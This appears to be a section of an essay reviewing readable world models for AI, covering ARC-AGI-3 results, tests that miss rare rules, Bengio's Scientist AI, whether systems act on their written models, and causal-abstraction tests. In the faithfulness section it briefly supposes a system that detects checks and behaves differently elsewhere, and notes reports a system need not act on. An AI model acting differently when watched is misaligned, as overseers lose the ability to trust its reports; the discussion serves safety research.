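The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Scores depend on how many levels the player completes and how few actions it needs, with 100% based on the performance of first-time human players. Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in its usual coding software, where it could also take notes and run code, and 99.2% with Schema. With Schema, it finished all 25 public games, using 57% as many actions as the human players.

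The team then removed parts of the system and ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest games:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 72.9% |
| Agent describes the rules in prose instead of code | 58.8% |
| No replay of past events | 62.3% |
| No search inside the program | 59.2% |
| No stopping at wrong predictions | 52.4% |

In one game without the replay, the agent changed its program to fit the current level better, and the share of past events that the program explained fell from 97.7% to 65.2%. In another, the agent assumed it could use refuelling stations repeatedly. Because nothing stopped it when a prediction failed, it carried on for 42 more actions, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy.

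The comparison with prose matters most for the choice of language. The same model played better when it had to write its beliefs as a runnable program than when it kept notes in prose. The program was also shorter, with 2,012 lines against 6,133 lines of prose notes after about 20,000 actions in MazeBench, a maze world of 256 rooms. The program also preserved what the agent had learned. The agent worked out early on that players slide on ice until something stops them, and it used that rule to solve a new ice maze about 25,000 actions later.

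### Models that pass their tests and are still wrong

All these systems accept a program because its predictions match recorded data, which is weaker evidence that the program is correct than it seems. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) tested a method that only looks up the most similar case it has seen. The method reproduced all eight test games exactly, but got only 30% right on situations chosen to exercise every branch of the rules.

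Random play has one advantage over the log from the tank site. As with the operator's coin toss, the choice of action doesn't depend on the situation. But random players rarely reach the situations that matter to good players. Aguilar Martín studied a game with a tiebreak rule that decides 2.5% of random games but about half of those between competent players. A program without this rule can pass every test if the rule decides none of the sampled games. Such a program was right about at least 98% of the states its planner visited, but won only 40.4% of games, compared with 49.5% for a player with the correct rules.

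The expected harm from a missing rule is

```
harm  =  cost of lacking the rule  ×  (1 − r)^N
```

where r is the chance that the rule comes up in one sampled game and N is the number of games in the sample. With r at 2.5% and five recorded games, the sample misses the rule 88% of the time. For a fault that affects the tank on one night in a thousand, a full year of records misses it 69% of the time.

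Extra examples didn't repair the program. The language models in the study, from the GPT-5 family, wrote down the rules they had been given and never inferred the missing one. Language models can sometimes infer rules, since Schema's agents began with none and found nearly all of them, but those agents used newer models and could choose their own experiments. In another game, Aguilar Martín built a flaw into the program by hand, and a better sample was enough to expose it. The program passed a test on 2,000 random games, but failed once a competent player's game replaced one of them. Testers should therefore sample the situations that the planner will seek out.

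It is even harder to tell whether a model is right when there is no data to compare it with. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, asked five language models to turn descriptions of nine games into formal models with players, states, actions and probabilities. Of 135 attempts, 134 passed a strict check that they ran and were consistent, but only 28 had the same structure as the reference model. Average agreement with the reference was 0.37, where 1 means identical. The most common fault was structure that the reference didn't have.

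Some of this disagreement may be harmless, because two good models can divide a situation into states differently, and the researchers had switched off the language models' reasoning. A more serious problem appeared in scenarios about social customs, where most of the systems wrote a model with a different structure when the country's name was added to an otherwise anonymous description. The name apparently brought in assumptions that the description didn't contain, so McDermott's complaint about labels applies to machines that write models as well as to people.

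These teams scored their programs on predictions and play, but didn't test whether people could read them. Djaffal and colleagues planned a human review but hadn't yet carried it out. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) came closest to a test with people in *Language and Experience*. Their system writes its models in a language for describing video games. Each model lists what kind of thing every coloured square is, what happens when two of them collide, and how to win or lose. The system keeps 20 candidate models, changes one rule at a time, and favours simple candidates that make its experience likely.

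A language model then turned the best candidate into advice such as "avoid yellow". In an experiment with 120 people and ten games, one group received advice from earlier human players, one received the system's advice and one received none. Advice helped people avoid risky moves and make key discoveries sooner, and people successfully learned from the system. This is encouraging for views generated from a formal model, but it doesn't show that players could have read the model itself or noticed a mistake in it.

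Tests of interventions are also limited. The researchers varied actions and starting positions, and Piriyakulkij and colleagues also rearranged the objects, for instance by putting three balls and three opponents into Pong, but the laws of the game always stayed the same. Cutting the alarm's wire replaces a law. A program can predict every move correctly and still be wrong about what happens when the wire is cut, for example if it calculates the overflow from the alarm.

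### Scientist AI: sentences as variables

All these models start from a limited list of things that can vary, such as pieces on a board. Scientist AI, Yoshua Bengio's proposal for an AI that makes predictions without having goals, uses sentences instead. In the version described in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), every variable is a true-or-false statement in ordinary language, mathematics or code. A neural network called the Predictor estimates how probable a statement is, given other statements.

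The training data separate what people say from what is true. Suppose the guard at the tank site misses one overflow in ten and never reports one that didn't happen. On rainy nights with the pump running, the tank overflows with probability 0.2, but the guard reports an overflow with probability 0.18. A system trained to imitate the log would learn 0.18. Scientist AI would record "the guard wrote that the tank overflowed" as an observation and treat "the tank overflowed" as a hidden variable. If the guard reports no overflow, the probability of an overflow should fall to 0.02 / 0.82, or about 0.024. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for software that would sort all text this way, but no algorithm.

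For harder questions, a second component called the Explainer generates further statements that might be relevant, such as "the drain is blocked". The Predictor estimates their probabilities and reaches an answer by averaging over several sets of statements. A reader can see which statements the answer relied on.

Allowing any sentence lets the model cover more, because nobody has to plan a variable in advance for the operator's bad back or a neighbour's complaint about water in the cellar. In the six-line pump model, each of these would need a new variable and at least one new line.

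Writing variables as ordinary sentences loses precision in several ways. "The tank overflowed" and "water came over the rim" are different variables, and no rule of the language guarantees that they get the same probability. Training is supposed to remove such inconsistencies, but a reader can't check that it has removed them all. The connections between statements are in the network's weights, so people can read the variables and the answers but not the mechanism.

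This matters for interventions because in a structural causal model, we can replace the pump's equation and see that the others are unchanged. In Scientist AI, we would have to ask about a sentence such as "the operator switches the pump on regardless of the weather", and trust the network to keep everything else as it was. The design uses do-notation only for the release of its own predictions. This lets the Predictor estimate what would happen if the system released a given prediction. For example, a flood warning may prove false if publishing it leads the operator to start the pump. Training never rewards the Predictor for bringing about one result rather than another.

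### Whether the system relies on the written model

Suppose a pump controller comes with a written model that matches the site's records perfectly. An engineer who approves the model has approved the controller only if the controller acts on that model. A model is *faithful* to the extent that it matches what the system relies on, which depends on how the model was produced.

The best arrangement is for the system to be able to plan only through the written model. The game player by Lehrach and colleagues works this way, because its search program runs the Python code to find out what a move does. If an engineer corrects a rule in the code, the player's choices change accordingly. This guarantees that the model engineers read is the one the system uses, though the model may still be wrong, as it was with the missing tiebreak.

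Two common changes weaken this guarantee. One is to let the agent also plan without running its program. Schema's agent may use its program to search for actions or work them out itself, so the program alone doesn't explain everything the agent does. When Zeng and colleagues removed the search tool, the agent reached one level with a program that had passed all 252 checks, but worked out its route without running that program. It took 233 actions, compared with 65 for the full system.

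The other change is to train a player on the written model. Stanford HAI's *Wolfgang Lehrach* (2026), a talk announcement, mentions doing this by reinforcement learning on top of a code world model. The trained network can then play without running the program. However, the network may have learned a shortcut, and correcting the program afterwards does not affect how it plays until somebody retrains it.

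At the other extreme, the model is a report that the system writes about itself. An engineer asks a controller to describe how the tank works, and it produces six sensible lines, but nothing forces it to act on them. Bengio and colleagues discuss this as "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a system to state what it actually believes. Their partial remedy is to use the Explainer's statements in calculating the final probability, and to penalise chains of reasons that don't support their conclusion during training. But the Predictor can also answer directly, and they acknowledge that the network might contain beliefs that no statement expresses.

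An engineer can at least compare a report with the system's choices. Suppose an overflow costs £100 and, according to the report, pumping on a rainy night lowers the chance of overflow from 0.8 to 0.2. A controller that used these probabilities to minimise expected cost would run the pump whenever doing so cost less than £60. If it leaves the pump off when running it costs £20, either the report or the engineer's assumption about the controller's goal is wrong. Such checks cover only the situations somebody tries, and a system that detected the checks could behave differently elsewhere.

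### Swapping internal states

In the remaining arrangement, researchers extract the symbolic model from a trained network. *Causal abstraction* tests whether the network works as that model describes. Suppose a network predicts overflows from the rainfall, the controller's settings and the storm's severity S, where a low S again means a violent storm. The researchers think the network internally computes whether the pump is running. In their symbolic model, a tank in rain overflows if S is below 0.2 with the pump on, or below 0.8 with it off.

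Researchers run the network on data from two rainy nights and record its internal state each time. Then they rerun it on the first night's data, but replace the part of the internal state that supposedly represents the pump with the same part from the second night.

| Run | Pump | S | Overflow according to the symbolic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First night | off | 0.5 | yes |
| Second night | on | 0.1 | yes |
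| First night with the second night's pump state | on | 0.5 | no |

Both original nights end in an overflow, but the symbolic model predicts no overflow for the mixture. If the network's output also changes to "no overflow", the researchers have evidence that they found the part of the network that represents the pump. They repeat this for many pairs and report how often the network's output matches the symbolic model's prediction.

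First they have to find the right part of the internal state. It could be a few neurons, or a direction in the space of all the neurons' activity, which a linear map can pick out. Or the information could be spread out in some more complicated way. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if researchers allow any reversible map. They proved that a perfect match then exists between any algorithm and any network that meets five conditions:

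- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to recover the input.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network gives correct answers on the task.

The first four conditions are easy for a large network to meet. The fifth only requires the network to get the right answers, and different algorithms can all produce those. The match exists because a powerful enough map can recover the input, calculate whatever the algorithm needs, and put the network into a state that produces the predicted output. The map then performs the computation that the test was supposed to find in the network. A similar freedom allowed bridging laws to take their predictions from a simulated computer instead of the simulated atoms.

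Experiments suggest that this is a practical problem too. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to answer "Juana". Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm that first works out which of the two names is repeated. Language models with random, untrained weights can't do the task, yet with a flexible map they agreed with the algorithm on 100% of swaps. The maps worked on sentences they hadn't been trained on. But for one algorithm on a different task, agreement stayed at about 50%, apparently because the map was too small.

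With linear maps, only the fully trained language model came close to perfect agreement. The restriction therefore makes the test informative, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is strong evidence that they store some concepts in other ways. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. In the meantime, researchers can run the same test on an untrained copy of the network. If they can find the pump with a simple map in the trained network but not in the untrained one, the network probably learned to represent it during training.

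### Can readable models compete?

Few developers will use a readable model if it makes their system much worse at its job. So far, readable models have done best where the rules are exact and data are scarce. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, a program written from the text of the rules got every test situation right. A neural network trained on 10,000 recorded moves got half of them right, and none when the researchers made the environment ten times larger. Schema's results are stronger evidence that a readable model doesn't have to make a system worse, because the same language model did better with a program than with prose.

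Neural networks can catch up when they have plenty of data. In Pong, where the first side to score 21 points wins, the agent that used PoE-World lost by about 12 points. A standard neural method lost by 21 after 100,000 steps of practice, but won by 17 after 20 million. PoE-World also needed software to turn the picture into a list of objects, and the researchers had to patch that software by hand for each game.

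Language models also have difficulty writing programs that model smooth physical motion. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) reports that these programs usually run and often predict the next step well, but contain the wrong kind of law. Adjusting a program's numbers can't add a mechanism it lacks. Planning with neural world models works well on such problems, but nobody can read or correct a law inside them. One compromise is to divide the work, as in *Code World Model* (2026), where a coding agent controls the state of a visual world through code and a learned video model draws it.

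These results bear on two objections to Ruthenis's plan for a readable model of the whole world. The first is that it would take too much labour. Machines can now do most of the writing, but reading is still slow. PoE-World's programs for simple Atari games can run to more than 4,000 lines. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need 20 hours to check a program of that length and nearly 28 years to check ten million lines. Ruthenis can reply that people would look up only the parts they need, as they do in Wikipedia. That works for a question about pumps, but a safety guarantee has to cover parts that nobody thought to look up. Other programs would have to do most of that checking.

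The second objection is that a readable model would leave out much of what makes a system capable, since a network's advantage may lie in knowledge that experts can't write down. Ruthenis points to science and technology as examples of readable knowledge, and Schema gives this argument some support. But Schema's environments were all programmed games, so each was certain to have a short exact description. Nobody knows whether a hospital or an electricity grid has one. Until somebody builds a readable model of such a place that predicts as well as a neural network, the objection still applies to the cases where safety matters most.
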